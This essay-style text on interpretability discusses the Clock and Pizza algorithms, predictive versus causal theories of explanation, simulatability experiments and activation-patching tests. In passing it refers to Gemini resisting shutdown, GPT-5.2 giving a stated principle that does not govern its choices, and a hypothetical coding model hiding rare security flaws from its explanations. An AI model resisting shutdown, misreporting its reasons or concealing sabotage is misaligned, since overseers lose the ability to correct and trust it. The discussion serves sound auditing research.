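Researchers can be unsure which method even a small network uses to get its correct answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, or clock arithmetic. They used a clock with 59 numbers, but the same arithmetic works on an ordinary clock with 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10+3=1.

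Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle at 30° intervals, so that 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method then adds the angles to get 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, rather than adding their angles. This midpoint lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, it is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15°. Other pairs that make 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, either at 15° or directly opposite at 195°. The midpoint for 5 and 8, for example, is at 195°. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form a pair of opposite slices, which give the method its name. The network only has to work out which pair contains the midpoint.

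The two methods give different scores to the possible answers. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for adding a and b and getting c are:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two inputs are but not on c, so for any given pair of inputs it scales every answer's score equally and doesn't change which answer scores highest.

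| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12+1=1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10+3=1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10+4=2 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails on the last sum because 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. A clock with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, though some pairs come close. The trained networks also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so inputs far apart on one circle could be close together on another. When the researchers left a Pizza-type network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

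Zhong and colleagues thought that a network's design influenced which method it learned. The Clock method has to multiply its inputs, which a network can do through attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. In a network whose attention the researchers held constant, the network's scores varied with the distance between the inputs, as the Pizza formula implies. When they isolated one circle, that formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. In a network with standard attention, the scores for correct answers depended much less on distance, and the researchers thought it was using the Clock method.

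When both methods get a sum right, predicting only the final answer can't distinguish them, but predicting the scores as well can, even without looking inside the model. How much a successful prediction reveals about the method therefore depends partly on how much of the output it has to match.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that the trained networks differ in this way. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they describe Clock and Pizza as two ways of carrying out a single, more general procedure. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out the right one. This is like finding a whole number below 91 from its remainders. If dividing by 7 leaves 3 and dividing by 13 leaves 10, the number must be 10. On this account, whether two networks use the same algorithm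 depends on how detailed the description is.

In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) downloaded trained networks of both types that Zhong's team had published and examined the layer where the methods should differ. In both, the activations they studied formed the flat disc that comes from adding or averaging two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

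If the critics are right, Zhong and colleagues did not find two trained networks that reach the same answers by different methods. The argument that correct prediction is not enough for explanation still holds, because both methods can be specified and they agree on almost every sum. The dispute further supports this argument, since both teams can easily predict the answers of these tiny networks but still disagree about how the networks produce them.

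### What the predictive side can say

A defender of prediction can reply that anyone can check a forecast, but it is much harder to check whether someone understands. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people accept an explanation largely because it feels right, and that this feeling comes partly from two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Alchemists surely had this feeling. The physician Galen presumably had it when he blamed melancholy on black bile, as did Ptolemy when he argued that the earth must be at the centre of the universe.

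Psychologists have found a similar effect called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand things such as toilets, zips and earthquakes (Meyers and colleagues, 2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*). The illusion seems not to affect their knowledge of capital cities, which suggests that explanations are especially likely to mislead us about what we know. Hindsight may also mislead interpretability researchers. Someone who traces how a model reached the answer 95 already knows the answer, so they can easily be convinced by a plausible path to it.

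But Trout's argument doesn't establish the predictive criterion. He thinks what makes an explanation good doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, and that the feeling of understanding is a valid sign of actual understanding only when the explanation is accurate. He also notes that the feeling sometimes accompanies very secure theories, such as Darwin's. Someone who believes that explanations must identify causes can accept all of this and use predictions to check whether the causes are right.

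A bolder defence requires that a person be able to predict what the target model would do on every possible input and after every possible change to its activations and weights. The counterexamples are much weaker against this criterion. Someone who could predict storms this thoroughly would know that moving the barometer's needle has no effect on the weather, and a similar expert on John Jones would know that he could safely stop taking the pills. Such a person could also distinguish the Clock and Pizza methods, because changes to the intermediate steps would affect them differently. It is hard to say what else about the model this person would need to know.

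The stronger criterion is still predictive because it tests forecasts that anyone can check one at a time, but those forecasts are no longer limited to outputs on ordinary inputs. James Woodward's theory bases causal explanation on what would happen under interventions, so a defender who adopts the stronger criterion has accepted much of the causal-mechanical account.

The exact copy also passes the stronger test. Its owner can forecast the effect of any change to the original by making the same change to the copy, without being able to say which activations matter or why. To exclude the copy, the defender has to require people to predict from what they know. They could not do this by memorising results, because even a network with only 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units that someone could switch off, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They would need a compact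 account of how the network works. Someone who had one would surely understand the network, but the criterion would then require knowledge of causes and compact principles as well as correct forecasts. Nobody has come close to meeting it for a large language model.

### Better predictions from less intelligible models

Better prediction does not always bring more understanding. Chirimuuta compares older models of how brain cells respond with the neural networks that now outperform them. One older model treats each cell in the motor cortex as a vote for moving the arm in a particular direction, and the vote gets more weight the faster the cell fires. If the cell for "down" fires strongly and the cell for "left" fires moderately, a scientist can see that the arm should move down and slightly to the left. The model relies on the false assumption that the cells' preferred directions are evenly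 spread, but scientists used it for nearly three decades.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to turn recordings from the motor cortex into movements of a cursor. The networks do this faster and more accurately than the best of the simpler methods, but their builders cannot say how they relate firing to movement. Chirimuuta found the same pattern in vision. Simple models predict how cells respond to dots and bars of light but do badly on natural scenes, while neural networks do well on natural scenes. One network trained on visual static, like that on an untuned television, still made fairly good predictions for films of real scenes, but even this success on a different kind of input did not give the researchers an explanation.

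Chirimuuta concludes that this kind of research involves a trade-off between prediction and understanding. Scientists learn from the networks "what is to be expected, but not why", and in particular not why the cells compute one function rather than another. She thinks better tools for reading the networks would not remove the trade-off, because an equation that captured everything the networks do would have too many terms for anyone to see what follows from it. She expects the trade-off where a system is too complicated for simple equations and scientists want to predict it outside the laboratory, and does not claim that it exists throughout science. Some neuroscientists have responded by proposing to define understanding as the ability to predict and control. Chirimuuta rejects this because it merely changes the meaning of the word.

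Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she confuses understanding a model with understanding what it is a model of. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two quantities, which may not match any of the factors, and he understands his model perfectly. Alice's model includes all five factors, but she makes arithmetic mistakes and always leaves one factor out. Her predictions are still better than his. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better, although she understands her own model less well.

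This example is not entirely fair to Chirimuuta, because it measures understanding by predictive accuracy, and she denies that accurate prediction is enough for understanding. Crook and Kästner do say that understanding also includes the ability to answer a range of questions and to intervene. Their case from research on working memory is more persuasive. Researchers trained networks with and without a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections. Both kinds could hold information despite distractions, but the networks with the mechanism coped better with losing connections, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The comparison gave the researchers evidence about what the mechanism might do in a brain, even though they had not fully explained either kind of network.

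The reply helps less when the network is what we want to explain. A neuroscientist can tolerate an opaque network if it helps explain the brain, but someone investigating why Gemini resisted shutdown can't set aside Gemini's opacity in the same way. The reply does apply to the tools interpretability researchers use. For example, they don't need to fully understand the readable network that Lindsey and colleagues trained, as long as it helps them understand Haiku.

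### Explanations that are partly false

Chirimuuta also concludes that if the older models give more understanding despite being less accurate, understanding can't require an accurate description. This conflicts with Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth requirement, that the statements in an explanation be true. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses a similar idea to defend simple explanations of complex AI models.

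His main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision. If a model turns down a loan application, LIME creates many variations of the application, with a different salary, debt or credit score, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the variations closest to the original most heavily. The largest weights in the sum indicate which features mattered most. In one case, researchers used LIME on a program that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, and found that it was relying on snow in the background. Someone who assumed that the program looked at the animals would have predicted its answers well until it was given a photo of a husky in the snow.

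Critics object that LIME produces rationalisations, because its weighted sum works quite differently from the original model and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher answers that scientific models often misrepresent what they describe and still explain it. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, yet students who learn it understand, to a significant degree, why objects fall. On his account, a person understands why something happened if they grasp information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. This doesn't require the weighted sum to match the original model perfectly or to use a similar algorithm.

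The defence works better for some errors than for others. LIME's weighted sum misdescribes how the image program combined its inputs, but it correctly shows that the snow affected the answer, so an engineer would know to collect photographs of huskies in snow. The carrying story about Haiku, by contrast, is wrong about the steps the model took. Fleisher is stricter when a person is owed reasons for a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, that should be the actual reason for the decision. An explanation that matches the model's verdicts on similar applications but names the wrong factor would leave her trying to raise her income when something else had counted against her.

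## Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict outputs

The applicant could check the bank's reason by asking what the model would do with the same application and a higher income. If people who have read the reason predict the new decision better than people who haven't, the reason carries some information about the model. Researchers have turned this check into a standard experiment. They call the predictor, which can be a person or another language model, the simulator.

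### How the experiment works

The basic version has four steps:

1. Choose held-out inputs, which the explanation was not written about, and record the target model's outputs without showing them to the simulator.
2. Ask the simulator to predict each output without an explanation.
3. Give the simulator the explanation and ask for predictions on the same inputs again.
4. Subtract the first score from the second. The difference is the simulatability gain.

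If the simulator predicts 70% of outputs correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation improves accuracy by 9 percentage points. An experimenter who tested the simulator only with the explanation might credit the explanation with the full 79%.

The inputs need to be held out because an explanation can reveal the output it explains. LIME, for example, usually comes with its own estimate of the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs that were explained. They found none that compared the results with a baseline of unexplained examples.

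The experiment comes in two forms. In forward simulation, the simulator studies explained examples and then predicts the outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees one input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts what the model will do with an altered version of the input. With the loan model, the simulator in a forward test might study explanations of sixteen past decisions and then predict the decision for a seventeenth applicant. In a counterfactual test, the simulator would read an explanation of one refusal and predict the decision if that applicant had half the debt. The forward test shows whether the simulator has learned how the model generally behaves, and the counterfactual test shows whether the explanation identified what mattered in one case.

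A gain of 9 points is more impressive if there was little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 79% gives 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3, and a rise from 90% to 93% gives 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.3. A value of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative value means it misled the simulator.

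In another variant, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained two simulators, one on examples with explanations and one on the same examples without them, and scored the explanations by the difference in the simulators' accuracy.

### Precision and generality

An explanation can be true and sensible and still give a wrong impression of the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to get there too, but it answered no.

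The team measured how often this happens. For each explanation, language models wrote several follow-up questions, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so the team would discard that question. It then calculated two scores from the questions that remained:

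precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer ÷ all remaining questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

If the model gives the answer an explanation implies to eight questions out of ten, the explanation's precision is 0.8. An explanation is more general when it applies to more varied questions. For example, "humans don't eat meat" is more general than "Muslims don't eat pork", though it may be much less precise. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated across the explanations the team studied.

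On yes-or-no questions, the explanations had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.39). Training a model to give explanations people like may therefore not make its explanations more informative about the model.

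A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because the measure has no baseline. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were about as hard, someone who knew all the right answers would have predicted the models' outputs almost as well without reading any explanations.

### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal included a baseline by testing how well people predicted outputs before seeing explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates and tested them on two small neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions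 again. Half of the outputs in the test were wrong, so students could not do well just by working out the right answer.

Only two results were clear. LIME improved students' accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from around 71%. In the counterfactual tests, students' accuracy improved by about 10 points, from around 63%, when a method showed them the most similar case the network had learned. Combining several methods produced no clear improvement. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

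An explanation of one output may not help someone predict the output for a changed input. In one case, the network had rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and a method called Anchor produced the rule that sentences containing "bittersweet" were very likely to get this rating. Students then had to predict the rating after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and a few other words were changed. Anchor's rule didn't help, because it covered only sentences containing "bittersweet". The new rating was negative, and only 7 of the 13 predictions that students made with the various explanations were right.

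The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had given its output. As with the plausibility ratings for GPT-4's explanations, the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and only some participants could see the weights; the others saw just the predicted price. The versions gave the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

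Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, so showing people more of a model does not always make it easier to predict.

The first experiment ended with an odd apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overvalued the apartment because it added the full amount for every bathroom. All participants tended to follow the model too closely, but those who could see the weights corrected its price less than those who could not. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to the American average.

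The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth but disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, correctly predicting the model's inflated price may also have made people's own estimates somewhat worse, because they had that figure in front of them when they gave their own.

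A person can know exactly how much value a model will assign to a third bathroom without noticing that the amount is absurd. This result is a warning for anyone who plans to rely on human overseers, although the model in these experiments was far simpler than a language model and the participants were not experts.

### Simulators that already know the answer

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models as simulators to predict the target model's outputs. But a language model can often do the target model's task itself. Any simulator that can add will predict Haiku's correct sums without an explanation, so neither the false explanation that Haiku carries digits nor the more accurate one that it uses parallel paths would improve the predictions.

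The usual remedy is to balance the test so that the target model is right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half. Suppose that there are 100 inputs. A simulator that always gives the true answer will match the target on the 50 it got right and on none of the 50 it got wrong, for a score of 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator has to match 70 outputs. At most 50 of these can be correct outputs, so at least 20 must be errors, which is 40% of the target's errors. In general, if the simulator matches a share c of the correct outputs and a share e of the errors, then

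score = (c + e) ÷ 2, so e = 2 × score − c

A simulator that scores 0.7 must match at least 40% of the errors, because it cannot match more than 100% of the correct outputs. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match 50% of the errors.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found scores above 0.7 on several datasets when the simulator had only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, without any explanations or any of the target's outputs. The simulator could not have reached these scores by knowing the true answers, so it must often have made the same mistakes as the target. One likely reason is that the researchers chose some groups of answers because the target tended to confuse them, such as physician and surgeon, and another model may confuse them too.

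The team was re-examining ConSim, a test that some of the same researchers had published in 2025. The target models were classifiers that sorted biographies by occupation, news by topic, and other texts by sentiment or emotion. In the fullest versions of the test, a simulator received 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted the classifier's outputs on 20 others. The team repeated this with 50 random selections of texts. It tried three kinds of explanation: concepts found in the classifier's activations, weights showing which words mattered, and short reasons written by a separate language model, since the classifiers could not write their own.

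For three of the four simulators, average scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.68 with or without explanations. Concepts generally added 1 to 3 points. Word weights produced a statistically significant gain for only one simulator, and written reasons for none. The fourth and weakest simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation, though the drop was not always significant.

Even the content of the explanations seemed to make little difference. For the occupation "dentist", one method produced a concept with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against that occupation, which is much less helpful for telling dentists from physicians and surgeons. Yet one simulator's average score on these three occupations was 0.712 with either method.

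Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators were mostly classifying the texts themselves and paying little attention to the target classifier. On IMDB film reviews, simulators without examples of the classifier's outputs gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, so they matched the classifier only about half the time. Simulators generally scored worse when instructed to reproduce the classifier's output even if they disagreed with it. The explanations helped most with fine distinctions between emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own knowledge was less useful. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little new information.

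ConSim replaces the names of the answers with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1, so that simulators can't rely on what they already know and have to learn what each label stands for from the examples and explanations. To test this safeguard, the team wrote an explanation that only attaches the word "surgeon" to the label for surgeons, and so on for the other classes. It contains no information about how the classifier makes decisions, but it scored about 2 points above the best real method and 14 points above no explanation. When the real names were visible, it added only 0.2 points. Removing the class names from explanations would not fix the problem, because a concept such as "teeth" also reveals which label means dentist.

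The researchers recommend that future tests include an empty explanation like this one as a baseline, extra examples of the target's errors, and new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot easily solve themselves. They also recommend using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting the results for each. They want enough repetitions for stable estimates, and reports of both the size and the statistical significance of any gain. Their own simulators did not fully meet these recommendations, since they had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger simulators might make better use of explanations.

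### When models explain themselves

Other studies published in 2026 found larger gains from models' explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answer yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and explain their answers. Two language models then predicted how each of these models would answer altered versions of the questions. On average, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve.

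These gains may be partly due to a greater willingness to guess. The simulators had to decide whether they could infer an answer, and on one kind of question the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The explanations helped people much less. When 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations were persuasive but uninformative. The researchers cite one volunteer as an example of how a plausible detail can mislead people. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the volunteer concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

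The language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance for yes-or-no answers. Chen and colleagues had found that, on questions from the same dataset, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But they had asked what an explanation logically implied, a narrower task than guessing what a model will do. So a large improvement in a language model's predictions is not good evidence that people's predictions would improve as much.

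In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the same researchers compared several kinds of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulator, GPT-5 mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The researchers tested 1,204 pairs of questions and counted how many more predictions exactly matched the model's answer when the simulator also had an explanation of the first answer.

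| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A short justification that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
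| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Hong and Roth tested whether the large gain from step-by-step reasoning is evidence that the reasoning describes the model that produced it. They gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the gain came from information that was not specific to Llama.

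In one case, the model was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without the reasoning, the simulator predicted that the model would say 1890. After seeing the reasoning, which mentioned this mismatch, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have pointed out the same mismatch.

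Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about individual cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second case that differed from the first in no more than two features, such as age and blood pressure. Most of the 7,000 pairs of cases came from real records, because artificial changes can produce cases that make no medical sense.

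Explanations from every model raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in all five families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on that knowledge.

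These studies and Poché and colleagues' work found different effects of explanations on a simulator's predictions, probably in large part because their designs differ. Poché's team used reasons written by a separate model and tested the simulator on unrelated texts, whereas Mayne's team used the target model's own reasons and tested the simulator on nearly identical cases, where a stated reason is more likely to apply. Results also differ on which simulators benefit. Hong and Roth's weaker simulator gained the most in their first study, while Poché's weakest lost accuracy. But the experiments with swapped explanations support Poché's main concern, because they show that an explanation can improve predictions mainly by helping the simulator with the task.

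The gains may also depend on having questions with only a few possible answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The new explanations included confident, specific claims about what would change the Qwen models' behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

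### Using simulatability as a safety test

A safety auditor has good reason to want explanations that improve predictions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but if the explanation is accurate, the auditor can predict that the model will refuse to discuss bath bombs and will help someone who asks for an "explosive device".

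The behaviour an auditor most needs to predict may be rare. If a coding model inserts a security flaw in one task out of every 1,000, a simulator that always predicts safe code will be right 99.9% of the time. Even an explanation that shows exactly when the model inserts flaws can then raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The normalised gain would be 100%, but in a test with 7,000 tasks it would depend on about seven cases. Adding more of the bad cases to the test, as Poché and colleagues recommend for errors, would solve this problem only if the auditor already knew how to find them.

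A failed prediction can be more informative than a high average accuracy. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. This one pair of cases was enough to show that the stated principle did not govern its choices, and suggests that it was sparing the women. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Across the models in the study, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. The rate was around 7% for the most capable models.

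Finding such a case depends on choosing the right change to the input. If the researchers had changed only the pedestrians' ages, GPT-5.2 might have followed its stated principle. Mayne and colleagues accept that good average results may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee about the worst case. They also note that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that nobody knows how well the results carry over to models that have one.

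When people predict a model's outputs, an auditor should score their predictions rather than rely on how well they feel they understand the model. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident, but their predictions hardly improved. The apartment experiments suggest testing separately whether people notice when the model's output is wrong.

Rewarding models for explanations that help simulators, as *Self-CTRL* suggests, could make the explanations more useful in ordinary cases. But if the reward is average accuracy on ordinary inputs, the coding model would lose almost no reward by omitting its one flaw in a thousand from its explanation.

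## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internals

An explanation may improve a simulator's predictions just because it helps with the task, but researchers with access to a model's activations can test the explanation more directly. If the explanation is that a certain group of units holds a partial sum, they can replace those units' activations and see whether the answer changes by the expected amount. On the causal-mechanical account, the result matters because explaining something means showing what produces it.

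### From causal processes to interventions

Wesley Salmon, who devised the example of John Jones and the birth control pills, came to think that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes that led to it. On his account, a causal process can carry a mark. A dent in a moving car stays with it, but if a roadside rock distorts the car's shadow, the shadow regains its shape a moment later. The moving car is therefore a causal process and its shadow is not. On this view, the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because no causal process runs from its needle to the storm.

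Tracing a process doesn't show which of its features matter. When a billiard player strikes a ball, the cue passes on both momentum and blue chalk, but only the momentum explains why the ball rolls. The problem is worse in neural networks, because a unit often passes numbers to every unit in the next layer, so almost everything in the network has some causal connection to the answer.

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver shifted the emphasis from processes to mechanisms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a mechanism in this sense as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain a phenomenon. An explanation of the heartbeat, for example, covers the chambers and valves, what each does, and the order in which they act. A part can have its own mechanism, as when a nerve cell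 fires because channels in its membrane open and close.

According to James Woodward's theory, an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome. It lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, control the outcome to some degree. The theory therefore adds a way to tell whether a part of a model matters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies it to neural networks.

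This theory handles most of the counterexamples to the predictive view. Shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but moving the light to shorten the shadow does not change the pole. If John Jones stopped taking the pills, he still would not become pregnant. Changing the activations in one copy of a network does not affect the other copy, so neither copy's answer explains the other's. A lookup table of answers has no entries for what happens when someone alters the network. On this theory, untreated syphilis can also explain a patient's paresis, even though most untreated patients never develop it, because treatment would have prevented the paresis.

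Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this tradition into a definition. A mechanistic explanation of a neural network must be:

- model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software that picks words from its scores or gives it tools
- ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions
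- causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows the chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps
- falsifiable, which means that evidence could show it to be wrong

Google DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini resisted shutdown is not mechanistic by this definition, because it came from prompts and the chain of thought. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify these as evidence about the system. They don't dismiss such explanations as useless.

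They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's real ones over a given range of inputs. The explanation that Haiku adds by carrying the one is behaviourally faithful wherever Haiku adds correctly, but the traced paths suggest that it is not explanatorily faithful.

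### Removing, swapping and scrubbing

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example to show how to test an explanation of a network's internal steps. A network adds three single-digit numbers. The proposed explanation is that it adds the first two, stores the sum in a group of units, L, and then adds the third. The network's answers can't confirm this, because they would be the same if it added the last two first.

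The crudest test is ablation, in which researchers disable L by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If the network can no longer add, then L matters, but the test doesn't show what L holds. A calculator also stops adding without its battery, even though the battery doesn't store the numbers. Researchers often do the reverse too, keeping only a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour, and ablating everything else to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own.

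Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model correctly names Juana as the recipient. In a second run, Juana is the giver, and the model names Kristi. Researchers copy activations from one place in the model during the second run into the same place during the first. If the answer changes to Kristi, that place carries information about who gave the mango.

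An interchange intervention is a patch for which the explanation implies a definite result. For the adding network, it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on 1+2+3, which gives 6.
2. Run it on 4+5+6 and save the activations of L, which should represent 4+5=9.
3. Run it on 1+2+3 again, but replace the activations of L with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with 9+3=12, the answer that the explanation predicts.

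An output of 12 rules out several other accounts of L, but not all of them. Each number in 4+5+6 is 3 more than its counterpart in 1+2+3, so the new answer depends only on how many of the numbers L carries, not which ones. A swap from 2+7+9 is more informative because its numbers differ from those in 1+2+3 by different amounts.

| What L holds | Answer after a swap from 4+5+6 | Answer after a swap from 2+7+9 |
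|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 7 |
| The second number | 9 | 11 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| The first two, not yet added | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 17 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 18 |

This is why Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. There are 1,000 ways to choose three digits, which gives a million ordered pairs of inputs. Even success on all of them would not show that the model has already added the first two numbers at L, because every swap would give the same answer if L held the two numbers separately. To find out, researchers would have to alter only part of L, or check whether its activations are the same for 1+5 as for 2+4.

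Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation with swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. If L holds only the sum of the first two numbers, then replacing its activations in 1+2+3 with those from 2+1+8 should still give 6. If L also carries the third number, the answer may change. Researchers make such swaps throughout the network at once. They replace activations that the explanation treats as relevant with ones from inputs it treats as equivalent, and they replace the rest with activations from any input. If the model performs as well as before, the details that the explanation leaves out probably don't matter for those inputs. Scorzato worried that people who simplify a neural network can't easily know whether the details they leave out matter.

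To score an explanation that is only partly right, researchers use interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the predicted output ÷ all swaps tried

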